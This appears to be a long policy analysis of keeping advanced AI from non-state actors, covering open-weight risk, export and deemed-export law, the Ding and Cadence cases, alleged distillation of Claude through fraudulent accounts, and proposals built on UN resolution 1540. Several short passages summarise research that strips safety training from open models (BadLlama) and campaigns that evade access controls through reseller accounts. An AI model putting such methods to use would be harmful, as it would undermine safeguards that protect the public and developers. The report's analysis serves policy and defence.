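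Developers can also test the risk before release. In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It remained less capable than the company's closed model o3 and was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. The method is sound, but outside testers would have been more convincing because OpenAI wanted to release the model.

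A restriction in one country may also achieve little, because Chinese developers have published many of the best open models and an American ban would not remove them from the internet. It could leave researchers and companies around the world relying on Chinese models instead of American ones.

### The case for restricting it

Critics answer that publication is irreversible, so a developer that misjudges the risk cannot correct the mistake. A company that finds a criminal using its closed model can ban him, change the model or withdraw it, but these measures do not affect published weights that thousands of people have already copied.

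Safety training is also easy to remove from open weights. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 fine-tuning an open Meta model to answer harmful requests while keeping its general abilities. A more promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and found that the models resisted a good deal of later training on such text. But a user could still supply the missing information in a question, and the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

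The argument about marginal risk becomes weaker as models improve. Each new open model may add little risk beyond the one before it, while the whole series adds a great deal. Someone who compares each model only with the last would never find a reason to stop approving them. The comparison should include a fixed starting point, such as what a group could do with the internet alone.

On present evidence, a general ban on open weights would be hard to justify, since it would deprive many people of real benefits to prevent a harm that researchers have not yet measured. Requiring tests of the strongest models before publication is much more reasonable, because testing costs little compared with training and happens at the only point when a decision can still make a difference. Export law is badly suited to requiring such tests because it exempts publication.

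### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish his own program. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, finding that source code can be expression and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

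Opponents of a ban say that weights deserve the same protection as source code, because researchers publish them to share what they have learned. However, weights are closer to a finished machine, since nobody can read a trillion numbers and understand them the way programmers read the source code they write to exchange ideas. Courts have also allowed some limits on code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, even though it accepted that the program was speech.

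No court has decided the question for model weights. A law covering only models with a demonstrated ability to help make weapons would probably have a better chance in court than one based on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, because the government would have to show a judge what harm it was preventing. BIS avoided the problem in 2025 by exempting published models, which also left small groups free to download them.

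## Know-how: employees, design technology and copying a model through its answers

A rival that cannot get a model's weights may still learn to build a similar model. It can hire an engineer who knows how, buy chip design software, or train its own model on the first model's answers. US export law partly covers engineers and design software but barely covers the answers.

### When telling someone counts as an export

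Technical assistance, such as advice over the telephone, is controlled only if the information is "required", which in the US regulations means "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item reaching its controlled performance. If an Nvidia engineer tells someone in Shenzhen how to arrange an H100's tensor cores so that they can all work at once, the advice probably meets this test, because the arrangement is part of what gives the chip its high TPP. Advice on how to run a design meeting does not meet the test, even if it is useful to a chip company.

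The test works much less well for AI models. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, general-purpose models have no dedicated entry on the US list, so advice on training them is not "required" for anything listed. A researcher who explains a training method to a foreign laboratory usually needs a licence only if the laboratory is in an embargoed country or on a restriction list, or if the researcher knows of a prohibited use such as chemical weapons.

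Since October 2022, the United States has also required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if their help involves no American equipment or information.

Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer who moved from China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, while one with only Chinese citizenship and a US work visa counts as Chinese. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum.

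When BIS expanded the chip controls in 2023, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements. Unless another control applied, an American chip designer could therefore show a Chinese employee technology that it could not have emailed to China.

### A Google engineer's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors,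 an intern used Ding's Google identity card while Ding was in China to make him appear to be at the office.

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of that proof, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

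The dates help to explain the ruling, which concerned what Ding intended while he was copying the files. He did not apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing power, until late 2023. A Zhisuan document about copying Google's platform also dates from November 2023. Both suggest what he wanted by then, but are weaker evidence of what he intended a year earlier.

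On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions. Ding is also appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

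The facts suggest why prosecutors did not charge Ding with export offences. He had been a US permanent resident since 2021, so giving him access was not a deemed export by Google. Sending the files to China would have been an export if they contained controlled technology, but his lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). Under trade-secret law, copying the files with the intention of benefiting someone other than Google was enough, and prosecutors did not have to prove that any page had crossed a border or was "required" for a listed item.

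Trade-secret law is therefore better suited than export law to an employee who already has access, as Khan did when he copied the centrifuge drawings. However, it protects only information that the owner keeps secret, and it punishes theft only afterwards. On the verdict that still stands, Ding took the files for his own business, not as a broker for the Chinese state, and his case is weak evidence about a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

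On 19 October the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that the department said had given Zhisuan seed money. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions law does not require proof that Ding meant to help Beijing, so the government could use it despite losing the espionage convictions.

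### Chip design software for a military university

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, makes electronic design automation tools, which engineers use to design and test chips before production. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the country's military leadership. The United States had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers that it believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

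According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence admitted that its export control officer told staff about the listing on the day it happened, but that its Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center. Employees installed hardware on the campus, and university staff downloaded software and chip design technology from Cadence's portals. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

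Cadence ended this relationship in September 2020. A month later it let the alias transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip company with close links to the university, and kept supplying Phytium until February 2021.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) lists 56 violations through the alias, involving exports worth $45.3 million, and two more through Phytium. Cadence agreed to a $95 million civil penalty and nearly $118 million in criminal penalties. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the total was $140.6 million, about three times the value of the exports. Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025) reported that Cadence was expected to serve three years of probation. The plea agreement required a judge's approval.

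The customer was a state university, not a private group seeking technology for itself. Cadence had clear warning from the Entity List, but salespeople who earned commission ignored it for years and hid the real customer from the company's compliance staff. The downloads did not pass through customs, but the sales left contracts, emails and account records that later made it possible to prove the case. A small front company would probably leave much less evidence.

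### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do this with a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

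| Company accused | Exchanges claimed | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata (technical information sent with each query) traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its public product plans |

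Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had used commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. The resellers acted much like the chip brokers, although ordinary answers from Claude are not controlled goods. In a memo to a House committee earlier that month, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying its models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model but did not name a company.

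Anthropic said it was highly confident in its findings and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. But it did not publish the account records, and it has a commercial interest in hindering competitors. It also supports export controls on chips and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that US officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to one US official, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

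Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which are good independent evidence that Chinese developers use American models in this way. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train an Alibaba model. These developers disclosed their methods, however, and the documents do not show that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax used false accounts.

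The closest thing to official confirmation is a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees state that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. This is stronger evidence than a company's claim alone, but it may not be entirely independent, because Anthropic had said it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities.

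One US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, which seems more plausible. If an average answer were 1,000 tokens long, Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges would come to 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the 15.5 trillion on which the company trained Kimi K2. That is too little to have replaced the main training, though carefully chosen answers can improve particular skills out of proportion to their volume.

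Small groups could benefit indirectly from copied models. Anthropic warns that these models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and anyone can download them if their developers publish the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that an open model was misused, but it does not show that the model got its hacking skills from distillation.

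### Whether any control covers a paid query

US export controls barely apply to ordinary queries, because BIS has historically not treated the use of software on an American server as an export. An answer could be controlled technology if it contained, for example, secret design details for a listed centrifuge part. Millions of answers about programming and data analysis would not normally count as controlled technology.

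The November 2026 rule on remote access and the Remote Access Security Act both concern the use of chips, not questions put to a model. A company that queries Claude buys answers and does not control the chips that produce them. The House has passed the act, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

The developers' own terms are more directly relevant, since Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. Breaking these terms is not a crime in itself, and distillation is not illegal. Lying to get access could be fraud, as prosecutors in Singapore argue in the server case. But a US court would need evidence against people who are mostly in China.

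Financial sanctions could cover queries to a model more clearly than export controls do. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the official notice for one MiraclePlus fund, which prohibits all transactions with the fund except imports of goods. Similar sanctions on an AI company would make it illegal for an American developer to sell answers to that company. But a reseller with false accounts could still hide the real customer. The government would also first have to argue that collecting answers from a paid service was theft of a trade secret, which would be difficult because the developer had chosen to sell them.

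### Proposed measures against distillation

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) credits the model with forcing a year of unresolved policy arguments into one news cycle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft.

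By mid-October, the administration had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Instead, it has used warnings and diplomacy. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Congress is considering at least two bills. The AI Cyber Defense Act would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) reports that the House science committee received the bill in October. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), a sponsor says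 that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

The other bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urges Congress to pass it and the government to add the Chinese laboratories involved to the Entity List. She thinks this would allow more time to develop American models safely. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

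Defining distillation, even in voluntary standards, is a sensible first step, because a broad definition could cover a university that compares two chatbots or a small business that uses one model's answers to improve another. Entity List designations would be quicker, but they would mainly restrict exports such as chips and software to a listed company, and might not stop it from asking a model questions.

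### The cost of controlling people and publications

Controls on know-how can be worthwhile because buyers often lack skill. Aum Shinrikyo had a chemical factory but could not run it, and one experienced engineer might have changed that. Once someone has learned a method, nobody can take that knowledge back. An employer subject to deemed-export rules must at least decide who may see its most sensitive designs.

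But the rule depends on nationality and residence, which are poor guides to whether a person is trustworthy. It did not apply to Ding, and it would not apply to an American extremist working at the same company. It also burdens many people who have done nothing wrong. MacroPolo, a US think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. A strict rule would make companies wait for licences before employing many of these researchers on their best projects, or lead companies not to hire them.

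Employers can be penalized for asking too little or too much about an applicant's nationality, and some go further than the law requires. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle US government claims that its export control checks had discriminated against immigrants with permission to work.

Criminal investigations can also frighten people who are not suspects. The Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against espionage and technology theft from 2018 to 2022, and dropped several cases against academics. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. But each researcher who leaves takes know-how abroad permanently, and it is legal to do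 so.

Limiting access by job is a better approach. A company can restrict its most valuable files to the few people who need them, record every copy and investigate large transfers, regardless of the employee's nationality. These measures would have been more useful against Ding than a licence requirement. They cost money and slow work, since engineers often solve problems by looking at what another team has done.

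Restricting publications would do even more damage. In 2017 eight Google researchers, six of them from outside the United States, published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Chinese companies built on the paper, but so did OpenAI and Anthropic, and a licence requirement would have held them all back. SIPRI warns that controlling every transfer of widely useful models and training data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a narrow result with an obvious use in weapons, which researchers can withhold without a general control on AI research.

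## Proposals for a universal obligation on AI

A buyer who faces controls on chips, weights or know-how in one country can look for one without them. The UN Security Council faced the same problem with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its resolution 1540 obliged every state to keep those weapons from non-state actors. Several researchers now want a similar obligation for AI. Existing law already covers part of what they want, and other parts would be very hard to carry out.

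### What existing law covers

Using AI to build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon is already illegal wherever governments have carried out resolution 1540. Paragraph 2 requires them to prohibit non-state actors from making these weapons, whatever tools they use. Someone who makes sarin with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who uses a textbook, and anyone who knowingly trains a model for that person is an accomplice.

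Some terrorist groups also cannot lawfully rent computing power. The Security Council's resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of September 2001, orders states to stop people from making economic resources available to terrorists. The Council's sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida expressly cover resources used for internet hosting and related services. Renting H100s to either group would almost certainly break these rules. But the provider has to know who its customer is, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo before 1995 would not have been on any sanctions list.

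The controls in paragraph 3 of resolution 1540 apply to "related materials". An item counts as related material only if it is on a relevant list and could be used for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or its means of delivery.

An H100 passes the first test because it is on several national lists. It arguably passes the second too, since supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions. So on a literal reading, an AI chip is related material in a country that lists it. However, the resolution does not oblige any country to list chips, and its text is unclear on whether one country's list creates duties for another. If a national list did bind other countries, the United States could change every state's obligations by editing its own regulations, which other governments would be unlikely to accept.

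A general-purpose model fails the first test. The United States removed its only dedicated entry for model weights in November 2026, and none of the four supplier groups lists such models. Even a model that gave substantial help with a weapon would not count as "related material" until it was added to a control list.

Existing export controls may cover some specialised biological models. The Australia Group controls technology for developing or producing the pathogens and toxins on its lists, and in 2021 it added software for certain machines that assemble DNA. A licensing office could reasonably treat a private model trained to redesign a listed toxin as controlled technology. But the group exempts information in the public domain, and developers publish many biological models. In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, published Evo 2, a large model of DNA. Its developers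 voluntarily left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, but the exemption would have applied even if they had included them.

### The duties applied to chips, weights and know-how

The table applies the main duties of resolution 1540 to AI.

| Duty | Chips | Weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Ban on knowingly supplying a weapons project | Ban on theft and on knowing assistance | Ban on knowingly training someone for a weapons project |
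| Accounting | Register and physical counts | Log of each copy of a closed model | No workable equivalent |
| Physical security | Guards, locks and cameras | Isolated storage and limits on outgoing data | Staff vetting and restricted access to files |
| Border control | Customs checks | No workable equivalent | No workable equivalent |
| Export control | Licences | Licences for closed models | Licences for some kinds of assistance |

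The duties in paragraph 3 are a better model for AI than the ban on possession because they assume that legitimate companies hold dangerous materials and have to look after them. No private person has a lawful reason to own a nuclear weapon, but private companies develop almost all advanced AI, and a company acting on its own account is a non-state actor under the resolution's definition. A ban on non-state actors possessing dangerous AI would therefore apply first to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Governments could license these companies, but that would mean regulating AI development as a whole, which goes much further than a measure against terrorists.

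Accounting works for chips in large data centres, and a developer can record who holds each copy of a closed model. That record helps little once someone steals a copy, and it can't cover a published model with thousands of anonymous owners. Physical security is more promising for weights, since a government could require developers to protect the strongest closed models to a standard such as RAND's SL3.

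There is no workable equivalent of border control for weights or know-how. Licences could cover private transfers of weights, but a universal obligation that exempted publication, as export law generally does, would leave open the easiest way for a small group to obtain them. Without the exemption, governments would have to license publication, which in the United States would raise the unsettled question of whether weights are speech.

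### Three views of resolution 1540

Officials normally judge an export by the item, its destination, its stated use and its end user. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *1540 Compass*, the nonproliferation researcher Hyuk Kim argues that AI makes the first three less informative.

The item to be controlled is hard to define because AI is a set of general techniques. In 2020 the United States controlled certain software for analysing geospatial images, and one criterion was that the software used a deep convolutional neural network. Companies such as ride-hailing services objected that this described a common method of classifying images. A buyer's stated use is unreliable because the buyer can retrain the model. Kim cites a study in which researchers adapted a daytime surveillance system to work at night by training it further on infrared images alone. A buyer could also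 retrain civilian drone software to find military targets. The destination matters less because people can send software by email or rent chips in another country.

Kim sees a political danger in the remaining option, controls based on the end user. Governments may agree about prominent terrorist organisations, but their views of other buyers depend on their rivalries. Such controls could gradually turn resolution 1540 from a measure against non-state actors into one against states. Kim wants governments to reach a common understanding of how to tell the two kinds of actor apart, and does not propose a new resolution.

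US policy supports his prediction. The November 2026 rule on remote access depends on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters, so it treats an ordinary Chinese online business as a greater concern than an unlisted extremist group in Germany. Kim's remedy is less convincing, because governments often disagree about whom a broker is acting for. Officials in Washington and Beijing could accept the same definition and still dispute whether a Singapore company was acting for the Chinese state.

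In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) proposes that the Council expand resolution 1540 to explicitly cover AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for implementing the new provisions. She notes that an autonomous system designed to deliver such a weapon already counts as a "means of delivery". She also argues that AI could make existing weapons easier to produce, and that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, for example by spreading disinformation that undermines democracy.

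Punzi believes that the resolution seems to exclude dual-use technology because its provisions concern items with the specific purpose of spreading these weapons. That is true of the definition she quotes, which covers missiles and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver them, but related materials only have to be capable of such use. The supplier groups' lists include many kinds of dual-use equipment, such as fermenters and the machines that shape centrifuge rotors. General AI models are left out because nobody has put them on a list, and if the supplier groups did so, the Council could leave the definition alone. Her broadest claim would also make agreement harder, since governments disagree far more about what counts as disinformation than about what counts as sarin.

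Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, instead studies weapons that use AI, such as the autonomous drones reported in Libya in 2020, and expressly leaves aside AI's help in making weapons of mass destruction. In her view, non-state groups can get armed drones and targeting software much more easily than a nuclear or chemical weapon, yet resolution 1540 does not mention AI or autonomy. She suggests that the Council either amend the resolution or adopt a separate one on emerging technologies. Either option would involve private companies, better monitoring and new definitions of the threat.

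A separate resolution would be better. Resolution 1540 depends on a short list of weapons that almost every government has agreed to prohibit or restrict, but many armies are buying autonomous drones. Adding drones would reopen negotiations on a text that states took years to accept. However, customs officers can inspect a drone, so Nicolini's proposal would be easier to enforce than a control on model weights.

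### Treating chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They expect major powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Because terrorists are less predictable, the plan would limit what they can obtain. It has three parts.

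Sellers of AI chips would need a licence that identifies the chips and the recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, cameras would show whether the chips were still there, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones. Chips could also check their own location and stop working if someone moved them without permission.

Companies would protect model weights and research well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release a model for ideological reasons. The proposal does not require protection against the most capable states, because that could take years and would force companies to remove many of their Chinese researchers. It also includes an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

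Developers who give the public access to their models would train them to refuse dangerous requests and filter questions and answers. Verified researchers could get fuller access. Governments would test the safeguards. Developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

The paper bases its optimism mainly on historical precedent. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction out of self-interest, and after the Soviet collapse it paid to secure dangerous materials in Russia. The paper suggests that Washington could similarly persuade Beijing to safeguard its chips, since neither government gains if terrorists get them.

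This is a good argument for cooperation, but the comparison with uranium works only for large numbers of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough to make a bomb. A group with a few grams cannot make one. AI has no similar minimum, because a single server can run a large published model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that satellites can find undeclared data centres, but a satellite would not find one server in an office.

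The plan for chips would therefore do more to stop a group from training its own advanced model than from running someone else's. The agreement on publication matters much more for small groups, but it is the least developed part of the proposal, which doesn't specify who would test the models or what would happen to a country that refused to join.

### Plans for a supplier group

Other proposals would limit access to chips by agreement among the countries that supply them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would track their most advanced chips and follow the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips, which would give them a reason to join.

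A related proposal, Chips for Peace, would offer the benefits of advanced AI to countries that accept safety rules. Harvard JOLT, a law and technology journal, raises two practical questions: what the United States would gain from sharing its best technology, and which countries it should invite. A member might take the technology and give nothing back, or use it against the United States or its allies. But if the United States offers nothing, China could offer similar benefits and build its own group.

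*Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, goes further. The treaty's members could make and own AI chips only under monitoring. They could also ban outsiders from renting their chips or using their models over the internet. Such a ban would close the remote-access gap that the chip controls left open until 2026, but it would also cut off many ordinary customers.

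Company leaders took a similar idea to the G7 summit in June 2026. ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed cooperation on access to the most advanced models, a trade framework for chips and critical components that would exclude China, and joint responses to risks such as bioterrorism. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum on testing standards. According to PYMNTS, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead on standards. Both companies would benefit from rules that kept out Chinese competitors, and governments should take that into account when weighing their advice.

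Amodei's trade framework comes closest to a supplier group for AI. Such a group could work for chips, because a few countries control most of the supply chain. Taiwan makes most advanced chips but belongs neither to the UN nor to any of the four existing supplier groups, so a new group could include it more easily than a Security Council resolution could. A supplier group would work much less well for models, because without China it would have no influence over Chinese developers of open models.

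All these plans divide the world into member and non-member states. They would leave brokers with fewer places to buy, but like existing export controls, they would not cover domestic sales.

### The Security Council's discussions in 2026

The Council had discussed AI several times before 2026 without creating any obligation. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists meetings in July 2023 and December 2024, neither of which included a vote.

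On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, the Council issued a statement calling for "an effective system to counter terrorist use of new technologies", including drones and AI, according to Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*. Members agreed unanimously, but Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) described the talks beforehand as reportedly tense, partly because of the wording on technology. The statement does not legally require states to pass laws or control exports.

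Twelve days later the Council met again to hear warnings from founders of AI companies. The British foreign secretary called for rigorous testing of advanced models, more openness from companies and stronger defences against misuse (*Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The foreign secretary also proposed common global principles and standards, but not export controls or a specific duty to keep models from non-state actors.

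India came closest to the subject at an open debate Latvia convened on 24 November. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, called the possible misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern". ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that in the same speech he objected to countries using export controls and licensing to deny others technology for "strategic one-upmanship". He did not want developing countries to be mere consumers of AI with no say in how others develop and regulate it.

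The secretary-general, António Guterres, shared part of this concern. According to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies*, he told the meeting that most states had had little say in the technologies that would shape their futures.

The UN Security Council now has an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group partly answers a criticism in *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, that the Council had no structured access to technical advice on AI. The report also found that the Council had done little to work out when AI creates a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. The Council would have to find such a threat to adopt a new resolution like 1540.

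The Center does not expect the permanent members to agree on a new body for AI. It recommends using existing ones, for example by having the experts who monitor sanctions look for violations that involve new technology. The same approach could work for resolution 1540. Its text would not have to change for its committee to discuss AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, but the committee's members already struggle to agree on an ordinary work programme.

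### Whether the US-China dialogue covers non-state actors

The United States and China have held their own talks, which the American side initially presented as an effort to keep AI from non-state actors. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings, 2026). AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* links this to fears that criminals or terrorists could use Anthropic's Mythos model, which had exposed serious software flaws, to disrupt the financial system.

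China confirmed the dialogue on 19 May but described its purpose much more vaguely. According to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, a foreign ministry spokesman said it should help AI contribute to human progress and the common welfare. He gave no details of how it would work.

The topic became less prominent later in the year. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September American officials proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the talks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up the alert channel and continue the dialogue. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an "incident" and whether a stolen model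 would count, which matters here because theft is one way a non-state actor could get a closed model.

In November, Bessent planned to exchange best practices on testing models before release and on keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in China's state-owned Global Times. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

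By Bessent's account in May, the dialogue covers non-state actors, but neither government has announced a specific commitment to keep models from them. Testing models before release could serve that purpose if both countries agreed to withhold those that failed, but there is no public sign that they have discussed this. Bessent told Congress in September that he favoured more open models and that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important" (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). Both positions make agreement harder, since open models are available to anyone and China is the main country that Washington wants to keep from buying chips.

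### Objections and replies

Resolution 1540 could borrow lists that the supplier groups had already written, but no comparable list of dangerous AI abilities exists. The proposed limit at the level of an expert virologist shows how hard such a list is to write. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly on the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which asks about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. On this measure a model had passed the limit by early 2025, yet the trial with beginners that summer found no clear evidence that AI helped them complete the laboratory work.

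Supporters can reply that governments need not settle every case before they start. They could agree on a few tests for biological weapons that combine written questions with laboratory trials, then revise the threshold as evidence improves. The Australia Group updates its lists in much the same way. This is reasonable, but a threshold that takes years to negotiate may be out of date by the time it applies.

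Published models are a harder problem, because an obligation adopted now could apply only to future releases. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would prohibit only releases above a high threshold, so most open models would remain legal, and developers could keep publishing models trained without dangerous biological data. Both the United States and China would have to enforce the limit, because if only one did, a group could download models published in the other country.

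The rivalry between the United States and China affects every proposal for a universal obligation on AI, and either country can veto a Security Council resolution. At the November summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

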